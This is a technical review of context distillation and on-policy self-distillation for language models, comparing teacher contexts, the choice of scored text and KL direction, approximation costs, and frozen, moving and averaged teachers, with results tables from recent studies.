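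*Cartridges* (2025) made practice material from chunks of a 484,000-token textbook, which was too long for its Llama model's 128,000-token window. Training leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores the result in a compact cache, which the model loads in place of the text. On a translation task, the model did as well with this cache as it did when reading a version of the book that people had cut to 60,000 tokens by removing irrelevant material.

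### Distilling documents

Organisations that want a model to know their documents usually use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds relevant passages for each question and adds them to the prompt. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether distillation could replace retrieval. The study used four collections of about 200 documents each: Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. Each collection had 1,000 test questions that could be understood without seeing the document.

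The model wrote practice questions about each document, 30 for every test question, and answered them with the document in its context. The researchers sampled both the questions and the answers at a high temperature to get variety. Training minimised the forward KL over the tokens of each answer. High-temperature answers contain some wrong words, but these do little harm with soft labels, which can still favour the right word. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the sampled words as hard labels, so the researchers sampled the answers for that baseline at a low temperature.

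Averaged over the four collections, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned on answers | Distilled | Untrained, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 35.6 | 80.7 | 88.4 | 89.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 31.6 | 81.8 | 87.7 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 22.5 | 72.5 | 79.2 | 86.8 |

Another language model graded the answers, and about 2% of its grades were clearly wrong in a manually checked sample. The Llama model reached only about 47% when trained to predict the documents without any questions. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) likewise found that generated question-answer pairs matter for answering questions from learned information.

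More practice questions helped, but fine-tuning needed about ten times as many to match what distillation achieved with 20 per test question. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model supplied both the answers and the target distributions, the 8-billion-parameter student averaged 87.8%, slightly less than when it learned from itself. Kujanpää and colleagues suggest that part of the student's training goes into imitating the larger model's style. Only the 3-billion-parameter model, which wrote poor practice material, gained from having a larger model write it.

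Distilling documents reduced the Llama model's general ability. Its average on six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 38.3% to 34.0%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 31.9%. To limit this loss, the researchers filled half of each batch with ordinary instructions and trained the student to match the original model on them. Combined with 200 practice questions per test question and a specialised question writer, this kept the MMLU-Pro score at 37.9% and raised accuracy on questions about the documents to about 90%, just above retrieval.

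Questions that combine facts from several paragraphs were harder. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of such questions, the distilled Llama model improved from 53.0% to 73.7%, but the original model with retrieval scored 79.5%. The distilled model with retrieval did best, at 82.1%. Without retrieval, the distilled model may have fallen short partly because each practice question had concerned only a single paragraph.

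Later results are less favourable to closed-book answering. Cho and colleagues, whose students recovered about two thirds of the benefit of having a research paper in the prompt, also tested biomedical articles. The model ranked up to five answers and scored 1 if the correct one came first, a half if it came second, and so on. The Llama model averaged 0.151 without training on the article and 0.748 with the article in the prompt, while their best student reached 0.486. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) also reports that models answer substantially better with the source in the prompt than from memory. The studies differ in documents, questions and scoring, so it's hard to say why Kujanpää and colleagues came so close to retrieval. Where exact facts matter and the documents are available at the time of use, the evidence favours keeping retrieval and using distillation as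 a supplement.

### How much of a solution to show

For a mathematics problem with a known solution, the teacher could see the full solution, an outline, a hint, or only the answer. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared five options in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, using the same training procedure for each. A "strategy" hint names a method or theorem, a "framing" hint describes how to look at the problem without choosing a method, and a "category" hint gives only the area of mathematics and the kind of object involved. These hints averaged 18 to 39 tokens, compared with 657 for a full solution. The scores below are average accuracy on three sets of competition problems.

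| Teacher's context | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Full solution | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Strategy | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Framing | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Category | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Answer only | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

Most differences between contexts are small, and each score is the best result from eight saved versions of the student, chosen separately for each set of problems, which favours lucky results. Tian and colleagues therefore repeated three of the conditions with three random seeds and averaged over all saved versions. Framing and category still beat the full solution by about one point at 4 billion parameters and half a point at 8 billion, but not at 1.7 billion. They suggest that worked steps may help a model that can't reconstruct them from a brief hint, but may also commit the teacher to one approach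 when the student has taken another. The full solution changed the teacher's predictions most at every size, so a large initial divergence is not a reason to choose a context.

An outline gives the teacher more than a hint but less than a full solution. In *Is More Privileged Information Better?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a separate model turn each solution into a starting state, a goal, constraints and a sequence of steps. At the three model sizes, students averaged 43.1%, 64.3% and 65.4% when their teachers saw the outline, and 41.1%, 61.7% and 63.6% when their teachers saw the full solution. At 4 billion parameters, an outline from another problem gave 61.8%, the same as no training, and an outline with scrambled steps gave 62.2%. Removing only the headings and layout still gave 63.6%, so relevance and order seem to matter more than format. Students trained with outlines also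 referred less often to a solution they hadn't seen, in 0.4% of answers to new problems instead of 2.2%.

These averages also use the best version of the student for each set of problems separately. When the researchers instead chose one version of each student for all three sets, the outline scored 0.7 points lower than the full solution at the smallest size, the same at the middle size and 0.7 points higher at the largest, so the evidence for a general advantage is weak.

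Hints can also work poorly. In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that initially solved 25.0% of the problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. After training, it solved 61.1% when the teacher's context contained full solutions and 66.7% when it contained only answers, but 31.1% when it contained three to five bullet points describing the main idea. Solutions that the same model had written in thinking mode worked best, at 69.4%. Each context was tested with one training run, and the competition has only 30 problems, so the lead of answers over full solutions could be chance. The 30-point gap between hints and full solutions is too large to dismiss as variation between problems.

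The two studies of hints ran their teachers in different modes. Shrestha and Tessier kept both teacher and student in direct-response mode for this comparison, so the training signal came entirely from the reference and the wording around it. Tian and colleagues put the teacher in thinking mode, which changes its predictions regardless of what the hint contains. This may be why a sparse hint did no harm in their study, although the studies also differed in training data and in the length of the attempts.

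Several other comparisons suggest that the full solution often adds little on competition mathematics. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026), which adds a preference-based objective to the usual matching, gave a 4-billion-parameter model's teacher the reasoning and answer, the answer alone, or flawed reasoning with the right answer. The model's scores under the three contexts differed by no more than about half a point on each of three tests. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that, averaged over five model settings, an unrelated problem and its solution made a better context than the correct answer. Most of these comparisons change both the amount of reasoning and access to the answer, so *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) holds access to the answer constant across six forms of reasoning.

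Full solutions have a clearer advantage when they contain something the model doesn't already do. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) trained models on chemistry questions and on arithmetic in base 9, where 12 − 4 = 7. The students' peak gains were smaller when the teacher saw only the final answer than when it saw a full reference response. A base-9 answer alone gives little indication of how to do the steps, and a model that usually works in base 10 is likely to do them in base 10. Robert and Qader say that complete demonstrations give the largest gains when the length of the model's answer is tightly limited, though they consider rich contexts less stable.

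## Choosing whose text the loss is computed on

Once developers have a context and a set of practice questions, they have to choose the text on which to compare the teacher and student. Three procedures are common.

The simplest procedure is to sample answers from the teacher, remove the context, and fine-tune the student on those answers as ordinary text. This requires only the teacher's text, not its probabilities. A second procedure uses the same answers but trains the student to match the teacher's full next-token distribution at every position, as Kujanpää and colleagues did in their document experiments. Askell and colleagues also matched distributions, but on passages taken from existing collections rather than written by either model. In the third procedure, the student writes the answers without the context, and the teacher computes its own distribution at each position with the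 context.

The first two procedures are off-policy and the third is on-policy. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a model that chooses what to do next.) The on-policy procedure looks like this:

```
for each training step:
    draw a batch of questions x, each with its context c
    for each question:
        y = an answer sampled from the current student, given x only
        for each position t in y:
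            q = student's distribution, given x and the tokens of y before t
            p = teacher's distribution, given c, x and the tokens of y before t
            loss[t] = KL(q || p)          # or KL(p || q)
        average loss[t] over the answer
    change the student's weights to reduce the average loss of the batch,
        holding y and p constant
```

In on-policy distillation, the teacher computes its distribution at every position in a single pass over the context, question and student's answer, so it generates no text. Sampling usually takes the most time, because the student must generate new answers whenever its weights change. An off-policy run can generate all its text and store all its targets in advance.

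### Compounding errors

A student trained on teacher text learns to continue text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Suppose that at each token the student has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing something the teacher would not have written. If it always recovers at once, a 1,000-token answer contains one such token on average. If it never recovers, because nothing in its training began from such a slip, the answer contains an average of 368. Real models fall between these two cases.

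Robots and game-playing programs that learn by copying an expert have the same problem. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) points to an earlier remedy, DAgger (2011), in which the learner acts and the expert then shows what it would have done in the situations the learner reached. Similarly, in on-policy distillation the student generates text and the teacher provides its next-token distribution at each position.

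If errors compound, training on student text should help most when answers are long. Piskorz and colleagues, who trained small students with larger teachers, found almost no difference on three tasks where the teacher's answers averaged 94 to 135 tokens, with the best on-policy setting reaching 72% and the best off-policy setting 73%. On mathematics problems with answers averaging 622 tokens, an on-policy setting did best at the lower of two learning rates, but they ran each setting only once. The benefit was clearer on harder problems. Among students trained on an arithmetic puzzle with three numbers and tested with four, those trained on student-like text scored 10% to 15% higher.

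### The direction of the divergence is a separate choice

Papers often pair teacher text with forward KL and student text with reverse KL. The pairing comes from an identity. If $P$ and $Q$ are the teacher's and student's distributions over whole answers, and $p_t$ and $q_t$ their distributions over the next token, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t\,\|\,p_t).$$

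Once both models' next-token distributions are available, forward or reverse KL can be computed on text from either the teacher or the student. Feng and colleagues point out that "on-policy" refers only to the source of the text, and they use forward KL on student text. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also uses forward KL on student attempts, and limits how much any one vocabulary entry can add to the loss.

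Piskorz and colleagues tested how much the source of the text matters under each divergence by sampling from blends of the teacher and student, including some that extrapolated beyond either model. With forward KL, accuracy on the three-number puzzle stayed above 80% for every blend. With reverse KL at the lower learning rate, accuracy fell as the text became more teacher-like. The source of the text therefore matters more with reverse KL than with forward KL.

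### Student text changes the average

When the context varies, the best student under forward KL predicts an average of the teacher's predictions under each context, weighted by the probability of that context given the question and the text so far. These weights depend on what generated the text.

The teacher writes under the influence of its context, so its words are evidence of which context it had. By Bayes' rule, the weight of context $c$ after the words $y_{<t}$ is

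$$r(c\mid x,y_{<t})=\frac{r(c\mid x)\,P(y_{<t}\mid c,x)}{\sum_{c'}r(c'\mid x)\,P(y_{<t}\mid c',x)}.$$

Di and colleagues prove that these are the weights for forward KL on teacher text, and that a student with this target produces whole answers with the same distribution as if a context had been drawn at random and the teacher had answered with it. On student text, the weights stay at $r(c\mid x)$ however the answer begins, because the student writes without seeing the context, so its words contain no evidence about which one the teacher has.

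For example, suppose the teacher's prompt specifies French half the time and German the other half, and the student's prompt specifies neither. The teacher's first word is in the specified language 95% of the time. After a French first word, the teacher's second word is French 98% of the time if the prompt specified French, but 30% of the time if it specified German, because the teacher then tends to switch to German.

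| Scored text and divergence | Weight on the French prompt after a French first word | Best student's probability of a French second word |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher text, forward KL | 0.95 | 0.946 |
| Student text, forward KL | 0.50 | 0.640 |
| Student text, reverse KL | 0.50 | 0.821 |

When the teacher's answers begin in French, 5.4% of them change language at the second word, and the student trained on teacher text learns this rate. Forward KL on student text instead teaches it to change language 36% of the time, because half of the teachers that score a French opening have the German instruction. Reverse KL reduces this to 18%, since its geometric average favours words that both teachers find acceptable. (The last row treats one position at a time, as the pseudocode does. Di and colleagues' reverse-KL target for whole answers also depends on how each choice could continue.)

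The problem doesn't arise with a single fixed system prompt, but it can with reference solutions. If a student starts a problem with algebra and the teacher's solution uses geometry, the teacher may favour switching to geometry halfway through. The calculation also assumes that the context doesn't depend on the student's attempt, but critiques like those Kara and Ersoy used are written in response to the attempt.

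### On-Policy Context Distillation

Ye and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, compared training on student text with training on teacher text for two kinds of fixed context. The first was a system prompt that earlier work had optimised for medical questions or for detecting offensive text. The second was a list of lessons that a model had drawn from its own attempts at other problems, without being told which attempts were correct. One mathematics lesson was that modular arithmetic often reveals repeating patterns. The experiments also used two games whose rules the model had to work out: Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, and Sokoban, where the player pushes a box to a target.

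The teacher stayed frozen, and training lasted 50 steps with 128 examples each. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers or games won:

| Context and model | Before training | Context in prompt | Off-policy student | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics lessons, Qwen3 8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Frozen Lake lessons, Qwen3 1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
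| Sokoban lessons, Qwen3 4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Medical prompt, Llama 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Safety prompt, Llama 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |

The on-policy student did better than the off-policy student in ten of the paper's eleven comparisons that used a teacher of the same size. The exception was the safety prompt on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where the two were level. The consistency is more persuasive than any single gap, since the on-policy student led by only three of 128 game maps on Sokoban and 14 of 1,000 problems in mathematics. But the off-policy students also trained with forward KL and the on-policy students with reverse KL, so we can't tell from these results how much of the gain came from the choice of text.

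Ye and colleagues also saved a version of each student every two steps and reported the one with the highest test accuracy, or the average of the best three for the system prompts. This favours the students over the prompted model, which had only one version. If the true success rate is 50%, the rate measured on 128 maps has a standard error of 4.4 points, so the highest-scoring of 25 equally good versions could easily look several points better than it is.

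A follow-up from the same group, *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), removes this doubt. It always used the final version and averaged over ten random seeds, and students still beat the prompted model, 21.4% to 18.2% on Sokoban and 31.1% to 23.8% on Frozen Lake.

This is surprising, because a frozen teacher should limit how well the student can do. Ye and colleagues suggest that the student benefits from practice questions that the prompted model never saw, though these come without answers and the student learns only from the teacher's predictions on them. The questions could still help if the teacher's mistakes vary randomly between them, because a student trained on thousands of questions may learn the teacher's consistent behaviour and miss much of the noise. In the follow-up, the teacher also received one of several lists of lessons at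 random, and the consensus of those lists may be better than a typical list. Reverse KL may also help by concentrating an imperfect student on the teacher's most likely answers, much as a majority vote does. Neither paper tests these explanations separately.

The choice of context mattered more than the choice of text. Ye and colleagues found that putting the model's raw solutions to earlier problems in the prompt lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.1% to 70.5%, while using lessons extracted from such solutions raised it to 77.4%. On Sokoban, Dong and colleagues found that putting raw game records in the prompt raised the model's success rate from 7.5% to 10.9%, but a student distilled from those records reached only 7.8%.

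Both papers also report that student text causes less forgetting. On IF-Eval, a test of following precise instructions, the Frozen Lake model scored 67.3% before training, 65.4% after off-policy training and 66.7% after on-policy training. On mathematics and Sokoban, the two methods differed by less than half a point. The more controlled study by Piskorz and colleagues suggests that forgetting depends more on the learning rate. Whichever model wrote the text, average scores on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at a rate five times higher. At equal learning rates, teacher text usually caused slightly less forgetting. To reduce forgetting, a lower learning rate is therefore worth trying before switching to student text.

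### The cost of full distributions

Ye and colleagues limited answers to 16,384 tokens in their mathematics runs. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the teacher's full distributions for an answer of that length contain about 2.5 billion numbers, which take up 4.9 gigabytes at two bytes each. The student's distributions take up another 4.9 gigabytes.

Most projects therefore approximate the distribution, either by sampling, as Snell and colleagues did, or by keeping the most likely tokens and grouping the rest into one extra category, as Askell and colleagues did. Sampling is unbiased but noisy. *Compress What You See, Not What You Say* (2026) uses 64 tokens and an extra category to store targets for 310 million positions in 56 gigabytes, whereas the full distributions would take about 93 terabytes for a vocabulary of 150,000. Grouping tokens can hide a disagreement within the extra category,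 so the approximate divergence is never larger than the true one.

Ye and colleagues summed the reverse KL over the student's 256 most probable tokens. This choice suits reverse KL, which gives little weight to tokens with low probability under the student. For forward KL, the tokens should be the teacher's most probable ones.

Simply dropping the unlisted tokens from the sum lets the student lower the loss by moving probability to them. For a fixed list, the shortened reverse-KL sum is lowest when the student gives each listed token only $1/e$, or 37%, of the teacher's probability. The effect is small when the list holds nearly all the probability, but *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports worse results without the extra category. Another solution is to rescale both models' probabilities so that the listed tokens sum to one.

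The estimate that takes the least compute uses only the token the student sampled. The difference $\log q(y_t)-\log p(y_t)$ equals the reverse KL on average. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared this estimate with ones that use the student's 1, 4, 16 or 64 most probable tokens, on competition mathematics. The single sampled token did about as well as the 4, 16 or 64 most probable tokens. Using only the most probable token did clearly worse, because a small change in the weights could change which token that was.

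The program in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) computes the exact divergence over the full vocabulary with far less memory, by processing the vocabulary in blocks and keeping only running totals.

### When student text makes training worse

Training on student text assumes that the teacher's predictions are still useful after the student has gone wrong. Li and colleagues tested this by taking student attempts longer than 16,000 tokens, cutting them off at various points and letting the teacher finish. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. In training, limits of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens per answer worked best. With a limit of 15,000, the student's predictions first became erratic near the end of its answers, and the problem then spread towards the beginning. *Pass the Baton*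 (2026) calls this loss of useful guidance "prefix failure" and lists remedies including cutting attempts short, having the teacher rewrite them, and letting the two models take turns.

A simpler remedy is to have the student write all its answers once, before training, and reuse them throughout, as in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026). This fixed text did better than fresh student text for 14 of 17 teacher-student pairs, and training was up to 11.4 times faster. For a 4-billion-parameter student with a 30-billion-parameter teacher, average accuracy on four mathematics competitions was 57.4% with fixed text and 44.9% with fresh text. The advantage of fixed text was greatest where the two models' lists of the 64 most likely next tokens overlapped least. Fixed student text also beat teacher text on both pairs where the two were compared, so training on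 the student's own mistakes still helped.

Their teachers were separate models. A teacher that shares the student's weights and differs only by a short instruction is probably much more similar to the student from the start. In that case, fixed text may not improve accuracy, but it should still save most of the compute used for sampling. A prompt that switches the teacher into thinking mode could create a larger mismatch.

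Li and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the student on teacher answers, which helped in their test. The same step lowered the final accuracy of the students that trained on fixed text. Their student started as a base model, which has had no training in answering questions, while the other students could already write usable answers.

Choosing only hard problems can also backfire. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter student solved at most 75% of the time and trained it with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The divergence kept falling, but accuracy did not improve in any configuration. Three runs of one configuration changed the score on a 30-problem competition by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points. The same code raised accuracy from 43.6% to 48.2% with easier problems and a weaker student, so a programming error is unlikely.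 They attribute the failure to the teacher, which they say continues a wrong attempt plausibly instead of correcting it, so the student learns to do the same. But the successful run used a different student, teacher and problem difficulty, so comparing it with the failed runs doesn't isolate the cause.

Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) found in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* that the teacher's signal was more useful on failed attempts than on successful ones. At points where an attempt could branch, they sampled many continuations to estimate how likely each next token was to lead to a correct answer. They then compared the distillation update with the update that would most improve the student's chances, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). For a 1.7-billion-parameter student on yes-or-no reading questions, the average similarity was 0.058 on failed attempts and 0.001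 on successful ones. Both averages are close to zero, and similarity varied enormously between tokens, so many individual updates pointed the wrong way. With a signal this weak, distillation could help in some training runs and hurt in others.

Which of these happens may depend on the teacher's context. The teacher in *Correcting or Continuing?* saw only the question and the attempt. Hossain and colleagues gave a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher the reference solution and had it continue from failed attempts. It reached the correct answer 77% of the time, compared with 37% for the student. Without the solution, the teacher also reached 37%, and with an unrelated solution, 32%. Even with useful references, the choice of attempts matters. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* reports that changing which student attempts were scored, while keeping the references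 fixed, could reverse the effect of training on other tasks. Before a full training run, a developer can repeat Hossain and colleagues' test on a sample of the student's failed attempts, cutting them off at several lengths to find where the teacher can no longer recover.

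## Where gradients flow and how the teacher is updated

When one network plays both roles, a weight update can change the teacher's predictions as well as the student's. Let $q_\theta$ be the model's next-token distribution without the context and $p_\theta$ its distribution with the context, both computed from the same weights $\theta$. At one position in the scored text, the gradient of the reverse KL has two parts:

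$$\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\theta\,\|\,p_\theta)=\underbrace{\sum_v \log\frac{q_\theta(v)}{p_\theta(v)}\,\nabla_\theta q_\theta(v)}_{\text{student term}}\;+\;\underbrace{\Big(-\sum_v q_\theta(v)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(v)\Big)}_{\text{teacher term}}.$$

The student term moves the unprompted predictions towards the prompted ones, which is the purpose of the training. The teacher term is the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning of the prompted model on tokens drawn from the unprompted model, so it teaches the model to ignore the context. With forward KL, the teacher term has a different formula but still moves the prompted predictions towards the unprompted ones.

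In the addition example, the student gave the correct leading digit, 6, a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.9. The gradient on the logit for 6 is −0.55 for the student and +0.40 for the teacher, so training raises the student's logit and lowers the teacher's. If the two sets of logits could move independently, in small steps of plain gradient descent, the two probabilities would meet at about 0.77. But the loss is zero wherever they meet, whether at 0.9, where the student has learned everything the teacher could teach it, or at 0.5, where the student has learned nothing and the teacher has lost the benefit of its written steps. A model that ignores its context on every question therefore also has zero loss.

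The usual remedy is a stop-gradient, which removes the teacher term by treating the teacher's probabilities as constants. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces SDPO, a method that gives the teacher feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message from a program. SDPO uses a stop-gradient because the teacher could otherwise drift towards the student and ignore the feedback.

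### A stop-gradient does not freeze the teacher

A stop-gradient only affects the gradient computation within each update. If the teacher shares the student's weights, each update also changes the teacher, and therefore the target at the next step.

Suppose the context always multiplies the odds of 6 against 5 by nine, whatever the weights. The student starts at even odds and the teacher at 9 to 1, which is a probability of 0.9 for 6. If the teacher is frozen, it stays at 0.9, and the student stops when it gets there. If they share weights, the teacher is at 81 to 1 (0.988) by the time the student reaches 0.9, and at 729 to 1 (0.9986) by the time the student reaches 0.988. The teacher always stays ahead of the student, and both approach certainty. This helps if 6 is the right digit, but if the context favoured the wrong digit, the model would become just as certain of the wrong answer.

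Many contexts lose their effect as the student absorbs them. For example, an instruction to answer in French changes little in a model that already does so, so a teacher updated along with the student could stabilize in that case.

There is also a theoretical argument for letting the teacher move. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, start from reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a higher reward. If there is a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the current model $\pi_k$, the best next model is

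$$\pi_{k+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_k(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(y,x)/\beta\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to question $x$. They assume that the model with an expert's worked example in its prompt approximates this improved model. The implied reward is then the log-probability of an answer with the example minus its log-probability without it. On this view each update should start from the current model, because the example shows in which direction to improve and not where to stop. In the odds example, the reward for 6 over 5 is ln 9 at every step, and continuing to maximise it leads to certainty.

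Whether that is desirable depends on whether the assumption holds, which Shenfeld and colleagues tested only at the start of training. On a benchmark of choosing the right software tool for a request, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 42% of the problems without an example and all of them with a matching one. The initial teacher was therefore good, but a teacher built from a half-trained student might not be.

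The loss is also harder to interpret when the teacher changes during training. The divergence may fall because the student has learned from the context or because the model has stopped using it. The second can happen even with a stop-gradient, because updates meant for the student also change the prompted predictions. Testing the prompted model's accuracy at intervals distinguishes the two cases.

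### Frozen, moving, refreshed and averaged teachers

Between a frozen teacher and one that follows every update, there are several compromises. Developers can copy the student into the teacher every few hundred steps, or keep a running average of the student's weights,

$$\theta'\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\theta'+\alpha\,\theta,$$

where $\theta'$ are the teacher's weights and $\alpha$ is a small number. This is an exponential moving average. A trust-region teacher instead mixes predictions. It runs the initial model and the current model with the context, and averages their log-probabilities with weights $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) derives the same mixture, with the running average as a substitute that avoids the additional pass through the initial model.

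| Teacher | Extra memory | Stability | Can its weights improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | One copy of the weights | Fixed target | No |
| Moving | None | Target changes at every step | Yes, but they can also deteriorate |
| Refreshed | One copy | Fixed target between refreshes | Yes, in jumps |
| Averaged | One copy | Target drifts slowly | Yes, with a delay |
| Trust-region | One copy, plus an extra pass | Target stays near the initial one | Only a little if $\alpha$ is small |

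A copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A frozen teacher needs no copy during training if the text is off-policy and the targets are already stored. A trust-region teacher needs no additional copy if the training code already keeps the initial model for another purpose.

Ye and colleagues compared the two extremes, a frozen teacher and a moving one, on fixed contexts. Their Sokoban student won 53.9% of games with a frozen teacher but only 18.8% with a moving one, far less than the untrained model won with the lessons in its prompt. On medical questions, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 56.8% with a frozen teacher and 50.0% with a moving one. Some runs with a moving teacher diverged during training. If the 18.8% comes from the best saved checkpoint, as in their main Sokoban experiment, stopping earlier would not have raised it.

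Hübotter and colleagues included the compromises in their comparison of teachers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with three random seeds for each teacher. The model initially solved 27.9% of 131 programming problems. The figures are percentages of correct solutions during the first 90 training steps, with standard errors.

| Teacher | Best accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | 36.1 ± 1.6 | 29.8 ± 1.3 |
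| Frozen | 48.8 ± 0.7 | 44.4 ± 0.2 |
| Averaged | 49.3 ± 0.3 | 45.3 ± 0.2 |
| Trust-region | 50.6 ± 0.9 | 45.6 ± 0.2 |

The moving teacher again did far worse, and its training eventually diverged. The other three performed similarly. Their differences in best accuracy were within the range of chance, but the averaged and trust-region teachers beat the frozen one in average accuracy by about a point, several times the standard error.

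The researchers conclude that the teacher improves by incorporating some of what the student learns. That could be true of the averaged teacher, although with their $\alpha$ of 0.01 the initial weights still make up 40% of it after 90 steps. The explanation is less convincing for the trust-region teacher, which stays very close to the initial model. If the initial model gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the current model gives it 0.99, a mixture with $\alpha$ = 0.01 gives it 0.902.

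Even the frozen teacher's targets could improve in this experiment, because its prompt included correct solutions that the student had generated in the same batch, and a better student generates more of them. Developers who want targets to improve during training can therefore update the teacher's context without changing its weights.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that a frozen teacher worked better than an averaged one on mathematics. They gave the teacher full solutions and trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Accuracy fell with both teachers, but with the averaged one it fell further and the answers became shorter. They suggest a feedback loop in which training makes the model more confident and terse, and the averaged teacher, which is built from that model, then favours even more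 confident and terse answers. The odds example behaves the same way.

Kim and colleagues describe their average as slow, but they used an $\alpha$ of 0.05. The initial weights' share of the average after $n$ updates is $(1-\alpha)^n$, which is worth checking before a run. With their $\alpha$, this share halves about every 14 updates and falls to 1% after 90. This may explain part of the disagreement with the programming results, although the tasks, models and contexts also differed.

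Shenfeld and colleagues also use an averaged teacher by default. They trained one model on three tasks in turn, and it kept what it had learned earlier, whereas a model given ordinary fine-tuning on the expert examples forgot much of it. This doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because the two methods also differ in many other ways. But a permanently frozen teacher makes least sense over a long sequence of tasks, because it lacks the skills the student has acquired since the start.

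None of these experiments measures the effect of periodically refreshing the teacher, which Ye and colleagues mention only as an option. Bhargava and colleagues found that a trained student improved further when its old prompt was restored, which suggests that a refresh can help. Their finding also suggests that a safe procedure is to train the student against a frozen teacher, test it with the context restored, and make it the new teacher only if it outperforms the old one.

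### Training the teacher on purpose

So far the teacher has been good at using its context from the start. A frozen teacher that isn't has little to pass on, so it may be worth training the teacher too. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*. They wanted smaller models to learn from a much larger one's actions on tasks such as customer service and travel planning, which require many turns of tool calls. Commercial developers often hide their models' reasoning, so the privileged information was the larger model's tool calls with their arguments, the tool names alone, or a hint that the smaller model had written after seeing a successful run. This information sometimes made the smaller model worse at first.

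Their method, π-Distill, trains the prompted and unprompted predictions of one network together. The teacher writes the text $o$, and each attempt earns a reward $R$ for success. With $\pi^T$ for the teacher, $\pi^S$ for the student and $\mathrm{sg}$ for a stop-gradient, the two objectives to maximise are

$$J_T=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi^T}[R(o)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^T\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(\pi^S)\big),$$

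$$J_S=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi^T}\Big[\frac{\pi^S(o)}{\mathrm{sg}(\pi^T(o))}R(o)\Big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{sg}(\pi^T)\,\|\,\pi^S\big),$$

and training maximises $\alpha J_T+(1-\alpha)J_S$. (This $\alpha$ divides the effort between teacher and student and has nothing to do with averaging weights.) The teacher learns to succeed with the privileged information while staying close to what the student might plausibly write. The student learns from the teacher's successes and failures, and the ratio in $J_S$ corrects for the fact that the teacher wrote them.

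The penalty in $J_T$ reintroduces the teacher term from the start of this section, which pulls the teacher towards the student. The reward counteracts this pull, because a teacher that ignores its context avoids the penalty but loses any successes that depend on the context.

The researchers also tested a version in which the student writes the text and only the student learns, from the reward and a reverse-KL penalty towards the prompted model. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model, as average scores on held-out tasks over three seeds:

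| Training | Travel planning | Retail customer service |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 3.4 |
| Reward only | 27.5 | 23.9 |
| Imitation of the larger model's full reasoning, then reward | 32.3 | 29.1 |
| Student text, reward and distillation | 37.5 | 27.3 |
| π-Distill, student objective only ($\alpha$ = 0) | 40.7 | 31.1 |
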